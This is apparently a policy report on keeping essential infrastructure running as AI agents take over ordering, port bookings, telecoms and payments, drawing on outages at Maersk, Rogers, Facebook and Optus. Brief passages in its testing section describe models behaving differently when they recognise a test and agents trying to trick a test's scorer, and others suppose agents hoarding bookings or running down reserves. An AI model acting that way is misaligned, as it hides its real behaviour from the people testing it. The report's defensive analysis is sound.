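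The two experiments produced conflicting results on which data to share. Jiang and colleagues found that sharing stock levels reduced the average variance of orders by 31% to 56%. Long and colleagues found that sharing stock levels helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse, while sharing the current week's customer demand reduced costs for every model. The stronger models did worse when five weeks of history were added than with the current week's figure alone. A company would have to test which data helps its own agents. Both games used a single product and models weaker than the best available in late 2026, so their figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a real supply chain.

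### Phantom bookings

A phantom booking reserves goods or space that the customer doesn't expect to use. Chen and colleagues explain that shortages encourage this because buyers have a reason to exaggerate their orders if a supplier shares out scarce goods by order size.

Suppose ten hospitals each need 100 boxes of a medicine and the supplier has only 800. It fills 80% of each order, so every hospital gets 80 boxes. Next time, each hospital's agent orders 125, expecting to receive 80%. Total orders rise to 1,250, the supplier can fill only 64% of them, and every hospital gets 80 boxes again. If the agents keep adjusting this way, orders grow by 25% each round. After ten rounds they are more than nine times the real need, and a manufacturer that takes them as real demand may produce far too much. Agents could go through those rounds in an afternoon, while human buyers might take months.

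In Air Freight News' *Port of Oakland harbor truckers speak out*, trucking executives allege that AI systems are already overbooking port appointments and shutting out other hauliers. They propose requiring a real container number for each booking. The executives' companies compete for the same slots, and their complaint does not establish how many bookings are false.

### Maersk and NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, the destructive software NotPetya reached Maersk, a Danish company that carried about one in seven of the world's shipping containers. It crippled Maersk's network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*.

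Two days after the Petya attack, about 78% of Maersk's vessels were moving normally and crews could still communicate with the company, according to FreightWaves' *Maersk still sorting through Petya aftermath*. The main disruption was on land, where the systems for bookings, terminal gates and cargo information had failed. Many sites returned to manual work, as Splash247's *Back to the future for Maersk in the wake of Petya attack* described. Most terminals were soon operating again, though some were slow. By the evening after the attack, Maersk was taking bookings through INTTRA, an outside platform. Its main customer systems reopened the following Monday, according to Fortune (2017).

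After the NotPetya attack, Maersk staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. To do this, they needed the records of who could log in to what, which Maersk kept on about 150 servers that copied changes from one another. NotPetya wiped every one that was connected. A server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline. BTW Media notes that this account comes from journalists, not an official investigation, and puts the total cost of the attack at $250 million to $300 million.

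Other companies can copy two of Maersk's preparations, the outside booking platform and the ability to work by hand, but the surviving server was luck. The 150 copies protected Maersk against a broken machine but not against a failure that hit all of them at once. Andy Powell, Maersk's security chief, later told a conference that offline backups are critical even in very large networks. Keeping one offline backup and testing it regularly would cost very little compared with the losses in 2017.

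Maersk also benefited from patient customers. Port Technology International's *Maersk Fights Against ‘Petya’ Cyber Attack Damage* carried a warning that many customers would postpone their bookings briefly, then start moving cargo to other carriers. Agents that can get a quote in minutes might not wait. If the other shipping lines were 90% full, they would have room for only two thirds of Maersk's cargo. Agents that each booked with three lines to be safe would fill that space with bookings they didn't need.

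### Controls and what they cost

A cap on an AI agent's orders can depend on physical stock. If a hospital has room for 600 boxes, with 250 on the shelf and 200 on the way, its agent should be able to order at most 150. The figures should come from warehouse records that the agent can't edit. The check costs almost nothing to run, but a tight cap can leave the hospital short when demand surges, so a manager has to be available to raise it.

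Deposits make phantom bookings expensive. A port might take a $20 deposit for each slot and return it if the truck arrives or the haulier cancels 12 hours ahead. Someone who left 300 slots unused would lose $6,000. An honest haulier with 50 trips a day would have $1,000 tied up for each day it booked ahead, and would lose $50 a day if traffic made 5% of its trucks miss their slots. Agents could still hoard slots until the cancellation deadline. The port could prevent this by requiring a container number for each booking and allowing one slot per container, but hauliers then couldn't book until they knew which container they were collecting.

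Sharing data on customer demand reduces the bullwhip effect, as the table of variances shows, but the shop has to reveal its sales to suppliers, who might use them in price negotiations. Sharing also means that one false sales figure could mislead every company at once. Suppliers can compare the figures with their own deliveries and return to fixed stock levels if the two don't match.

Buffer stocks protect people when the other measures fail. Suppose a region's hospitals use $200,000 of medicine a day. An extra 14 days' supply would cost $2.8 million, plus $560,000 a year if storage, finance and expired medicine cost 20% of the purchase price annually. That supply would cover a ten-day rebuild like Maersk's and leave four days for delayed deliveries. Using the oldest stock first reduces waste. Fresh food won't keep that long, so a food reserve must be mainly grain and tinned or frozen goods,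 and frozen goods need electricity. Air freight can replace some late deliveries, but it can also fail, as it did when CrowdStrike's update grounded flights.

Some governments require much larger reserves. Oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and Finland makes companies keep three to ten months' supply of certain medicines. But a national oil reserve doesn't help a filling station that has stopped receiving deliveries, so hospitals and emergency services also need fuel on site.

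Companies should build reserves slowly. Buying 14 extra days' worth of medicine in one week would triple that week's orders, while spreading the purchase over 140 days would raise them by only 10%. An agent trying to reduce storage costs may treat the reserve as waste and run it down. Companies should therefore leave the reserve out of the stock figures the agent sees and allow only a person to release it.

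The fallback for a port gate's booking system is paper. In September 2026, the eModal booking system failed for the TraPac terminals in Oakland and Los Angeles, according to Overdrive's *Port scheduling outage 'resolved,' but fleets could face fees* (2026). Bill Aboudi, who owns a small trucking company, suspected a software update. He said most terminals bypass the system when it fails, but TraPac's appointments were unavailable for all of one day and the next morning. Hauliers then faced possible charges for leaving containers at the port too long. A terminal can prevent these charges by not counting days when its booking system is down, although someone has to absorb the lost storage fees.

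A terminal with ten lanes might normally serve 2,000 trucks in a 16-hour day. If paper checks take ten minutes per truck, it could serve only 960, so medicine, fuel and food should go first. Clerks need a recent printout showing each container's location, customs status and any dangerous contents. Printing it several times a day is cheap. Training is more expensive because two half-day drills a year for 100 staff take 100 working days. Thieves may also try to collect cargo with forged papers, so clerks should confirm valuable loads by calling a number already on file, even though this slows the gate further.

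## Telephone and internet networks

Most fallbacks in other sectors depend on communications. A port can replace its booking system with paper, but its clerks still need a working phone to confirm a valuable load. Engineers restarting a dead grid have to talk to crews at substations, and staff who revoke an agent's credentials have to notify every system that accepts them. Communications and the electricity that runs them therefore come first in recovery. Mobile towers often have batteries for only a few hours, so in a long blackout grid companies and phone companies need each other to recover. They can prepare by agreeing which telephone sites get power first and by giving grid crews their own radios.

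A July 2026 outage at Telstra, Australia's largest phone company, showed this dependence. At its peak, it affected about 45% of calls and data, according to Senate inquiry evidence quoted in *Damning Telstra evidence shows consequences of Albanese Government inaction*, a press release from The Nationals, an opposition party. The outage disrupted regional trains in two states and payment terminals at up to 80,000 businesses, and 604 emergency calls encountered an error.

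### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers, one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies, ran its mobile and fixed-line services through one core network. In July 2022 it was on the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade to that core. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a study for the Canadian regulator, reconstructs what happened.

At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, staff were tidying up the settings of the distribution routers, which feed traffic into the core. They deleted a filter that limited which routes those routers passed on. A route tells a router where to send traffic for a group of addresses. Without the filter, so many routes reached the core routers that they ran out of memory and processing capacity, and within two minutes the core was failing across the country. More than 12 million customers lost service, and the disruption lasted about 26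 hours. The outage affected banks, hospitals, utilities and transport companies, among others.

The engineers' remote access to the routers ran through the same core, so they had to drive to the equipment. Their phones were on the Rogers network too. About five hours into the outage, the company was sending staff competitors' SIM cards so that they could talk to each other. The engineers didn't have the routers' error logs, and several changes had been made that night, so they first suspected the wrong change. They took about 14 hours to find the cause.

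Rogers had initially rated the upgrade as high risk. Its risk-scoring algorithm lowered the rating as each phase succeeded. By the sixth phase the rating was "Low", which exempted the change from laboratory tests and senior approval. An AI agent that manages a network could easily learn to make the same mistake. A safer score would depend on how much of the network a change can affect, regardless of how well earlier changes went.

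### Facebook, October 2021

During routine maintenance on 4 October 2021, a Facebook engineer ran a command meant to measure the spare capacity of the company's backbone network. The command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another, causing an outage of about six hours. A checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

A safety rule then made the problem worse. Facebook's domain name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, were at smaller sites around the world. If one of these sites lost contact with the data centres, it stopped announcing its routes so that users would go to a healthy site instead. With the backbone down, all the sites withdrew their routes at the same time, and the servers became unreachable even though they were still running. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*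 says that, from outside, it looked as if someone had pulled the cables from all the data centres at once.

Facebook's separate network for repairs also failed. A message on the mailing list of NANOG, a group of North American network operators, quotes the company as saying that its "primary and out-of-band network access was down". The loss of the name servers broke many of the tools engineers normally used to investigate. Staff had to go to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them. They then restored traffic gradually, because a sudden return of tens of megawatts of demand could have damaged electrical systems. Earlier drills had prepared them for this. BTW Media's *Meta's six-hour disappearance* notes that the detailed account comes from Facebook and that no independent investigation has confirmed it.

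### A separate network for repairs

Engineers use a management network to monitor and repair the main network. The two outages are strong evidence for keeping it separate from the main network, and Facebook's shows that a second set of cables isn't enough. The management network also needs its own name lookup, logins and copies of the essential tools. If engineers have to log in through a server on the failed network, they are locked out even when the second set of cables works.

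After its outage, Rogers built a physically separate management network and bought connections from other companies for its operations centre and other critical sites. Xona Partners judged this kind of redundancy mandatory and suggested adding satellite links. In the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024), the regulator noted that Rogers had confirmed carrying out all the recommended measures. A larger project, to give mobile and fixed-line customers separate core networks, was unfinished at the time of the assessment. Separate cores would keep a similar fault from taking down both services, but they cost more and give staff more to manage.

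A management network is also an attractive target because whoever controls it can reach every router. If AI agents help run the main network, they shouldn't have standing access to the emergency route. Otherwise a compromised agent could break the main network and then lock out the people trying to fix it. Engineers need emergency credentials that work at the equipment even when no registry is reachable.

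### Limits on routes and registrations

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks that announce routes to their neighbours. A router can limit how many routes it accepts from each neighbour. Suppose a business customer normally announces 40 routes and its provider sets a limit of 100. If the customer's router, or an agent configuring it, mistakenly announces the whole internet's million or so routes, the provider's router closes the connection at the 101st. The customer is cut off, but everyone else stays online. Rogers needed a similar limit inside its own network, where the core routers had no limit on the number of routes they accepted.

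Counting the routes a network announces won't reveal that one of them is false. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom, trying to block YouTube within Pakistan, announced a route to YouTube's addresses that spread around the world and made the site unreachable for about two hours. Filters can reject a customer's announcement of addresses that belong to someone else. Address owners can also publish signed records of which network may announce their addresses, and routers can discard announcements that conflict with those records. The records don't verify the rest of the path, so an attacker can still forge a route that appears to end at the right network.

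Mobile networks need another limit for signalling, the messages that phones exchange with the network to register and set up calls. Suppose 10 million phones try to register in the first minute after an outage, or about 167,000 a second, and the network can handle only 20,000 a second. The phones would set off a retry storm. If the network admitted 20,000 a second, all of them could register in under nine minutes. Rogers learned this from an outage in April 2021. When it restored service in 2022, it throttled registrations until every region looked healthy.

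### Priority for emergency calls and officials

Mobile standards let a tower signal ordinary phones not to connect, except for emergency calls. SIM cards can carry a special access class for emergency services, utilities or the network's own staff, whose phones can then connect when others can't. In the US, the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service gives officials and staff in essential jobs a PIN that puts their calls ahead of ordinary ones on congested lines, and a companion service covers mobile phones. Only people should hold these PINs, because an agent that used one to make hundreds of calls would crowd out the people the PINs are meant to help.

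Priority helps only while the network is working. When the network fails, phones are supposed to make emergency calls through any other network in range. In the Rogers outage, many phones stayed on the Rogers network instead, because its towers were still transmitting although the core behind them had failed. Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company, had a similar problem in a nationwide outage in November 2023, when emergency calls failed because phones stayed on 3G towers with no working network behind them. ABC's *Telcos to be forced to share real-time outage information* (2024) reported that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of that outage.

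A tower that loses contact with the core network should therefore stop transmitting, so that phones search for another network. Shutting it down can also block calls that would have gone through, as some Rogers customers did get through on older 2G and 3G equipment when the core came back intermittently. The other networks also need enough spare capacity. Canada's main phone companies agreed in September 2022 to carry each other's emergency calls, but Xona Partners doubted whether the other networks could have absorbed Rogers's more than 10 million customers, even for voice calls alone.

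### Optus, September 2025

On 18 September 2025, most calls to the emergency number, 000 ("Triple Zero"), failed on part of Optus's network for almost 14 hours, while the network kept working for most other purposes. Optus commissioned a review from Kerry Schott, a former director of the national broadband company. RNZ (2025) reported that Schott found at least ten mistakes in a routine upgrade. Optus gave its contractor, Nokia, the wrong instructions, and Nokia chose a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting calls. Ordinary calls still went through by another route, but most emergency calls did not.

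| Emergency calls during the outage | Number |
|---|---|
| Connected by another path within Optus | 84 |
| Connected through another company's network | 66 |
| Failed | 455 |
| Total | 605 |

The figures for connected calls come from TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that police have linked two deaths to the failure. Earlier reports had put the number of deaths at four.

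Like Rogers, Optus had misjudged the risk. ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* reported that staff had wrongly classed the upgrade as low-risk and urgent, so it bypassed senior review. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* reported that Optus had already done 15 similar upgrades. That was weak evidence of safety, because even if each upgrade had a 5% chance of causing an outage, 15 in a row would succeed almost half the time.

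Senior staff didn't learn of the failure for more than 13 hours, although customers had told Optus's call centres early in the day. The Edge Singapore reported Schott's finding that automated safeguards should have detected it within minutes. This is realistic even for a simple alarm that triggers when at least five of ten calls fail. The 605 calls averaged one every 83 seconds, so ten would take about 14 minutes, or longer at night. With three quarters of calls failing, any ten calls would have a 98% chance of triggering the alarm. If only 2% normally fail, the chance of a false alarm in any ten calls is less than one in a million. An alarm on total traffic would have missed the problem, because 455 failed calls are a tiny fraction of what a national network carries. Each essential function needs its own alarm, and automatic test calls could cover the quiet hours.

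Phones were also slow to switch networks. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* reported that the switch could take up to a minute, during which callers heard only silence and may have hung up. Optus had set a timer for emergency calls to 10 seconds to solve a problem with one model of phone, while other networks used 150 to 600 seconds. Optus has since raised it to 600 seconds, but Schott left the cause of the delays for industry and government to investigate.

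Optus accepted Schott's 21 recommendations, which include better risk management, practice in handling incidents, and telling customers about the delay. The regulator took Optus to court (SBS News, *ACMA sues Optus over 2025 network outage and failed Triple Zero calls*, 2026). Failures at other companies followed, and *Independent review finds Telstra failed to prioritise systems behind major network outage* (SBS News, 2026) reported the causes of one. *Senate report demands Triple Zero overhaul* (Crosby, 2026) noted that Vodafone, Telstra and Optus had all had new outages that year by the time the Senate inquiry finished in September 2026.

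The inquiry made 11 recommendations. Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands* (2026) lists the main ones:

- A public body should take over answering emergency calls from Telstra.
- Customers should be able to use another company's network when their own is unavailable.
- Phone companies should meet reliability standards, with substantial penalties for breaches and automatic compensation for customers.
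- People should be able to text Triple Zero.
- The government should review how authorities check on people whose calls failed, and commission an independent inquiry into the regulator's role.

A new body to answer emergency calls would probably not have prevented the 2025 failure, because the calls failed inside Optus's network before reaching Telstra's operators. Roaming would address the problem more directly, but only if phones recognise that their own network has failed and switch quickly.

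### Agents that call in bulk

Calls can also fail because too many other calls are ahead of them. An AI agent with a synthetic voice can phone a pharmacy to check its stock or a water company to report a leak. If a neighbourhood loses water, thousands of agents might phone the company at once, and each might call again every few minutes for an update. The company could publish the outage in a form agents can read, so that they have no reason to call, and reserve some of its lines for people.

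Emergency lines are much easier to overwhelm because they have few call-takers. Suppose a centre has 20 call-takers and receives 300 calls an hour, each taking two minutes on average. The table uses the Erlang C formula, a standard model of telephone queues, which assumes that calls arrive at random and nobody hangs up.

| Extra calls from agents | Share of callers who wait | Average wait for all callers |
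|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | Less than 0.1 seconds |
| 150 an hour | 16% | 4 seconds |
| 240 an hour | 55% | 33 seconds |
| 400 an hour | Nearly all | Grows for as long as the calls continue |

The third row represents only four extra calls a minute, which one program could easily make. Such calls could also be accidental. In the winter of 2022–23, emergency centres near Colorado's ski resorts received hundreds of false alarms from iPhones and watches that mistook skiers' falls for car crashes. Home-monitoring agents that all responded to the same false smoke reading could cause false alarms on a larger scale. In a deliberate attack in 2016, a web link that spread on social media made phones in several US states dial 911 repeatedly.

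Phone companies are best placed to stop AI agents from flooding emergency centres with calls, since they can see all of a customer's calls. For example, they could limit a bulk-calling account to two emergency calls at a time. An attacker with thousands of hijacked phones would stay under that limit, so emergency centres also need a plan to share calls with neighbouring centres.

### What a signed call proves

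Limits on each caller work only if the phone company knows who is calling. Callers can often display a false number, which is called spoofing. STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards that large US phone companies had to adopt by mid-2021, makes spoofing harder. The caller's phone company attaches a signed token to the call, containing the calling number, the number dialled, the time and one of three ratings for how well the company can vouch for the caller's right to use the number. The recipient's company checks the signature against the signer's public certificate.

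| Rating | What the signing company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who has the right to use the number |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether they may use the number |
| C | It only knows where the call entered its network |

The token doesn't show what the caller wants or whether the caller is an AI agent. A company that leases 1,000 numbers and gives them to sales agents can get an A rating for every call. YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion automated calls in 2021 and 53 billion in 2024. These totals include welcome calls, such as appointment reminders, but they are no evidence that signatures reduced the number of automated calls.

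An A rating can also be wrong. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The phone company Lingo Telecom had signed the calls with an A even though the displayed number was false. It later paid $1 million to settle the case. Many other calls arrive unsigned because older telephone equipment drops the token.

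Signatures are more useful for tracing calls and enforcing limits. If most of the unwanted calls to a water company carry one phone company's signature, staff know whom to ask for help, and the signing company can suspend the customer responsible. Emergency centres still have to answer unsigned calls, which may come from an old landline or a phone without a SIM card.

### Reserving capacity without shutting out disabled callers

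A centre that rejects synthetic voices could exclude people who can't speak or hear on the phone and depend on software to do it for them. Relay services, in which an operator or a program converts between text and speech, have served these people for decades, and AI agents can increasingly do the same. Asking callers to say a word or press a key to prove they are human could exclude the same people.

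Counting repeated calls is better than judging voices. In the example, the centre could send repeated calls from the same account to a second queue, staffed by four of the 20 call-takers. With 240 such calls an hour, only about 6% of other callers would wait, down from 55%. But the second queue would grow quickly, and someone who joined it after half an hour would wait about 30 minutes. A disabled person could die because of a sorting error, so the first call from any line should always go to the main queue, and an operator should scan the second queue for messages that describe an emergency.

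Relay services need an exception from these rules because they place many calls for different people and so look like bulk callers. They could pass on each user's own number so that the centre can count users separately. Registration might also help people who regularly use their own agents, but it should be optional because visitors and people with borrowed phones also have emergencies.

Texting gives people another way to reach help without an agent, if the replies also come as text. AAP's *Triple zero text function could be piloted after outage* described an Australian plan for a pilot in which an operator would phone back anyone who texted. A call back could help someone hiding from an intruder only if they could safely answer, and it would be little use to a deaf person. Clare Chapple, the Triple Zero Custodian, said the Department of Communications was working on the pilot. The custodian's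 role dates from March 2025 and includes testing the emergency system through simulation exercises, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian*. Agents can send texts even faster than they can make calls, so a text line also needs limits for each account and a separate queue for repeated messages.

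## Testing the design and requiring it by law

Testing lets an operator find weak safeguards before an emergency. It also gives regulators and the companies that depend on the service better evidence than a written plan does.

### Five tests in order

It makes sense to start with the cheapest and safest tests, because they can find faults that would make later ones dangerous.

1. In a tabletop exercise, managers, control-room staff and suppliers talk through a scenario, such as false payments at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.
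2. In a simulation, engineers connect thousands of agents to a model of the service.
3. In fault injection, engineers deliberately break parts of a copy of the system, for example by switching off the agent registry or installing a faulty update.
4. In a live switch to manual operation, staff halt the agents and run the real service by hand.
5. In a staged restart, staff bring the agents back in groups and clear the backlog.

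The table suggests pass criteria for the water company, using limits from the earlier examples.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Gaps in plans, authority and contacts | Whether any control works | Staff know who can halt each fleet and reach every supplier within 15 minutes |
| Simulation with many agents | Jams, herding and loose limits | How agents will behave in service | False payments never exceed $1.55 million in 150 minutes, in 300 runs |
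| Fault injection | Whether breakers, revocation and separation work | Faults nobody thought of; differences between the copy and the real system | The breaker acts within one minute, revocation within five, and nine of ten cells keep running |
| Live manual operation | Whether staff, skills and equipment are adequate | Performance during a storm or an attack | Minimum service level held for 72 hours without AI |
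| Staged restart | Whether agents return without repeating work or causing overload | Whether an attacker has gone | No duplicate payments; the backlog shrinks every day at full speed |

Managers should set the criteria for passing a test before it begins so that they can't lower them after a poor result. National goals would also make companies' results comparable. PCAST's *Cyber Physical Resilience*, a report by advisers to the US president, recommended goals that define "minimum viable delivery objectives" for essential services.

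The simulation needs many runs. If the design failed in 10% of cases, there would still be about a 4% chance that 30 runs in a row all succeeded. With 300 runs, even a 1% failure rate would go undetected only about 5% of the time.

The live test can harm customers, so the company might begin with one cell for one shift in mild weather, and end the test if water pressure falls too low. Testing cells separately can hide a staff shortage. Suppose each of the ten cells needs 14 trained people. The same 14 people could pass the test at every cell, but if all ten cells failed at once, the company would need 140.

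### What exercises have covered

GridEx, which NERC runs every two years, is North America's largest grid security exercise. More than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). They tested their emergency plans for two days, and a tabletop exercise followed on the third.

In one exercise scenario, drones attacked a switchyard at a nuclear power station and a transformer station. Utility Dive reported that participants found government guidance on drones inconsistent, and that utilities can usually deal with a drone only after it has landed. Exercises are good at revealing such gaps in legal authority. The American Public Power Association described more practical advice from the 2023 exercise, such as improving data links between control centres and having alternative ways to make voice calls. The Department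 of Energy's *Connected Under Pressure*, about a communications drill, similarly recommends practising with backup and emergency channels.

In 2024 the European Central Bank tested whether banks could recover from a cyberattack. It asked 109 banks how they would recover if an attack disrupted the databases of their core systems, and made 28 of them carry out a recovery test. It found that banks had plans, but that some needed to get better at meeting their own recovery targets and assessing their dependence on suppliers.

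A 2022 Bank of England test involving corrupted payment data led the Bank's Financial Policy Committee to recognise that finishing payments by the end of the day might sometimes do more harm than waiting. It would therefore be a mistake for a test to pass a system on speed alone if hijacked agents had sent some of the payments.

In 2024 CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents, the second set in the financial sector. They focused mainly on how companies and government agencies would work together. Public accounts of all these exercises mention no simulation of thousands of misbehaving agents, and no infrastructure operator appears to have published such a simulation. NERC plans the next GridEx for 2027, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). That exercise could simulate a fleet of agents switching on a million car chargers at the same time.

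### Why simulated agents may mislead

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though less well than people. If a model behaves well only when tested, a simulation would make the system look safer than it is. Tests can also cause misbehaviour that might not occur in service. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, the agents were mainly trying to trick the test's scorer, which a waterworks does not have.

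The simulated surroundings can be misleading too. If engineers give every agent the same input, the agents will seem more alike than they are. If the inputs are random, the simulation will miss events that reach all the agents at once, such as a storm or a false news report. More broadly, Thapa and colleagues say that AI security research often assumes transparent models and controlled tests, while operators have old equipment, suppliers' models they can't inspect and little time for testing. A supplier may also update the model after the test.

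A company can avoid part of this problem by testing its controls with simple programs instead of AI agents. A program that sends false payments as fast as possible will show whether the shared limit works, regardless of why a real agent might do the same. The company still needs to test with real models to find jams and unexpected cooperation, and should repeat those tests after every major update.

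### Why operators spend too little

The operator pays for spare capacity, trained staff and slower agents, but other people suffer much of the harm from a cascade. In the worst version of the earlier example, the water company directly lost $150 million, and the total loss reached $1.5 billion as the harm spread to others. Suppose safeguards costing $3 million a year would reduce the annual chance of this failure from 2% to 1%.

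| | Loss if the failure happens | Average yearly saving from the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Water company | $150 million | $1.5 million |
| Everyone else | $1.35 billion | $13.5 million |
| Total | $1.5 billion | $15 million |

The safeguards are worth to society five times what they cost, but the company would lose money by buying them. A haulier that slows its agents may also lose bookings to one that doesn't. And a company gains less from protecting itself if its neighbours remain exposed, because their failures can still reach it.

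### Standards, liability, insurance and public money

Binding standards make every operator meet the same minimum. They work best when they require a result, such as 72 hours of service without AI, because rules about particular technologies go out of date. Inspectors still have to check the tests, and a company might do no more than the rule requires.

Liability makes companies pay for harm to others, but usually only after a long dispute. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over its 2024 failure, which Delta said cost it about $500 million. Ten months after the failure, a Georgia judge was still deciding which claims could proceed. Contracts often cap what a supplier owes, and a bankrupt company can't pay. If the water company had only $300 million in assets, it could lose no more than that, and the safeguards in the example would barely pay for themselves.

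From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules cover software, including AI. They let people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving negligence, but they don't cover a port's lost business.

Insurers can charge careful companies less and insist on tests. But an insurer relies on its customers not all claiming at once, and 1,000 utilities that share a model could all claim together. After the CrowdStrike outage, the analytics company Parametrix put the direct cost to large US companies at $5.4 billion and estimated that insurers would cover only 10% to 20% of it.

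Public money is well suited to reserves that benefit everyone but earn no operator a profit. *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (Price, 2026) warns that if employers assume permanent automation is close, training and career paths could collapse and leave too few people for essential work. A government could pay some workers to stay in practice at this work. Private donors may help too. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reported that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". That purpose extends well beyond infrastructure, and donations don't oblige any operator to act.

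For essential services, binding minimum standards seem the best starting point, with public money for reserves that operators can't reasonably fund. Liability and insurance can then encourage companies to do more than the minimum.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Most existing rules are about keeping a service or its computers running, so they cover AI agents without mentioning them. The table includes two EU cybersecurity laws, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for finance and the NIS2 directive for other essential sectors.

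| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Reach to agents and suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (since January 2025) | EU banks, insurers and other financial firms | Manage computer risks, report major incidents and test systems; simulated attacks on selected firms, normally every three years | Agents count as part of a firm's systems; contracts must cover suppliers, and EU supervisors oversee the most critical ones |
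| NIS2 (national laws were due in October 2024) | Mainly medium and large organisations in energy, transport, water, communications and other sectors | Continuity plans; first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours | Operators must manage suppliers' security; cloud and data centre companies have their own duties |
| AI Act (infrastructure duties from December 2027) | Providers and users of high-risk AI in the EU | Risk management, logs, human oversight and robustness | Applies directly to some agents and their providers |
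| British operational resilience rules (fully in force since March 2025) | Banks, insurers and some other financial firms | Keep important services within a set limit on disruption in severe but plausible scenarios | Cover disruption from any cause; the Treasury can bring critical suppliers under direct oversight |
| NERC standards | Companies that run the North American high-voltage grid | Recovery plans for important control systems, with regular tests | Buyers must assess some suppliers' security risks |
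| US Coast Guard cyber rule (since July 2025) | US port facilities and US-flagged ships | Two drills and one exercise a year; security plans due by July 2027 | Agents count as part of a port's systems |
| America's Water Infrastructure Act (2018) | Water systems serving more than 3,300 people | Risk assessment and emergency plan, reviewed every five years | No direct duties on AI suppliers |

None of these rules sets a maximum time to stop a fleet of agents or requires a 72-hour test without AI. The British rules come closest to the approach described here, because they require a firm to decide how much disruption is tolerable and stay within that limit. DORA has the strongest controls on suppliers. Its first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the largest cloud providers but not OpenAI or Anthropic. No rule in the table gives an operator control over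 a stranger's agent, so the operator has to rely on its own limits and security.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in infrastructure were due to start in August 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The delay was partly because technical standards weren't ready. The first appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in preparation. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Some agents installed before December 2027 may therefore be exempt for years.

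The infrastructure category is also narrow. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that it covers only AI intended as a "safety component" in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A bank's payment agent or a port's booking agent falls outside the category.

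SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that, under draft guidelines, a system can count as a "safety component" if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, even if nobody intended it for safety. The water company's pump-scheduling agent might therefore count. It is less clear whether its purchasing agents would, because their failure would endanger health only if the chlorine ran out days later.

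The US has not designated the AI industry itself as critical infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, examines whether the industry meets the government's criteria. A designation would mainly help companies and agencies coordinate, so regulators would still need separate rules to impose duties on model suppliers. In *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards*, Keith (2026) reported on 2 December that technology and policy experts want AI developers and infrastructure companies to cooperate more.

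### Resilience and the speed of adoption

The case for acting soon is that changes become more expensive once a service depends on AI. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study published on 3 December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, a decision that still exposes them to cyberattacks. They add that fewer people will be able to step in as AI replaces workers. They think the current rush of investment can cover the cost of resilience, but only for a limited time.

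In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience can also be a national advantage. Jackson expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, so a country should aim for the largest benefit after subtracting the cost of accidents. Suppose two countries could each gain $100 billion a year from AI. One starts immediately but loses $30 billion a year to accidents, while the other starts two years later and loses $10 billion a year. The second country's total net gain catches up nine years after the first country started, and then pulls ahead.

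Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical, and a country that starts early might also learn to prevent accidents sooner. Jackson extends the argument to companies, but it is weaker there because a company can leave others to bear much of the harm from a cascade, while a country bears most of the harm from one within its borders.

The main objection to legal requirements is that they delay useful technology. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes mostly postponed the problem without fixing it. Delay can be harmful if an agent would have found leaks or spotted an intruder. But the OT Cyber Coalition favours wider use of AI for defence and also wants resilience to become a central aim of US AI security policy, so some in industry see no conflict between the two.

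The objection is strongest against a rule that requires the same paperwork for an agent that drafts maintenance notes as for one that runs pumps. It is weaker against a requirement that companies be able to keep essential services running without AI. Companies could still adopt agents quickly wherever they had a working backup, and the rule would slow them mainly where a failure could cut off people's water or power.
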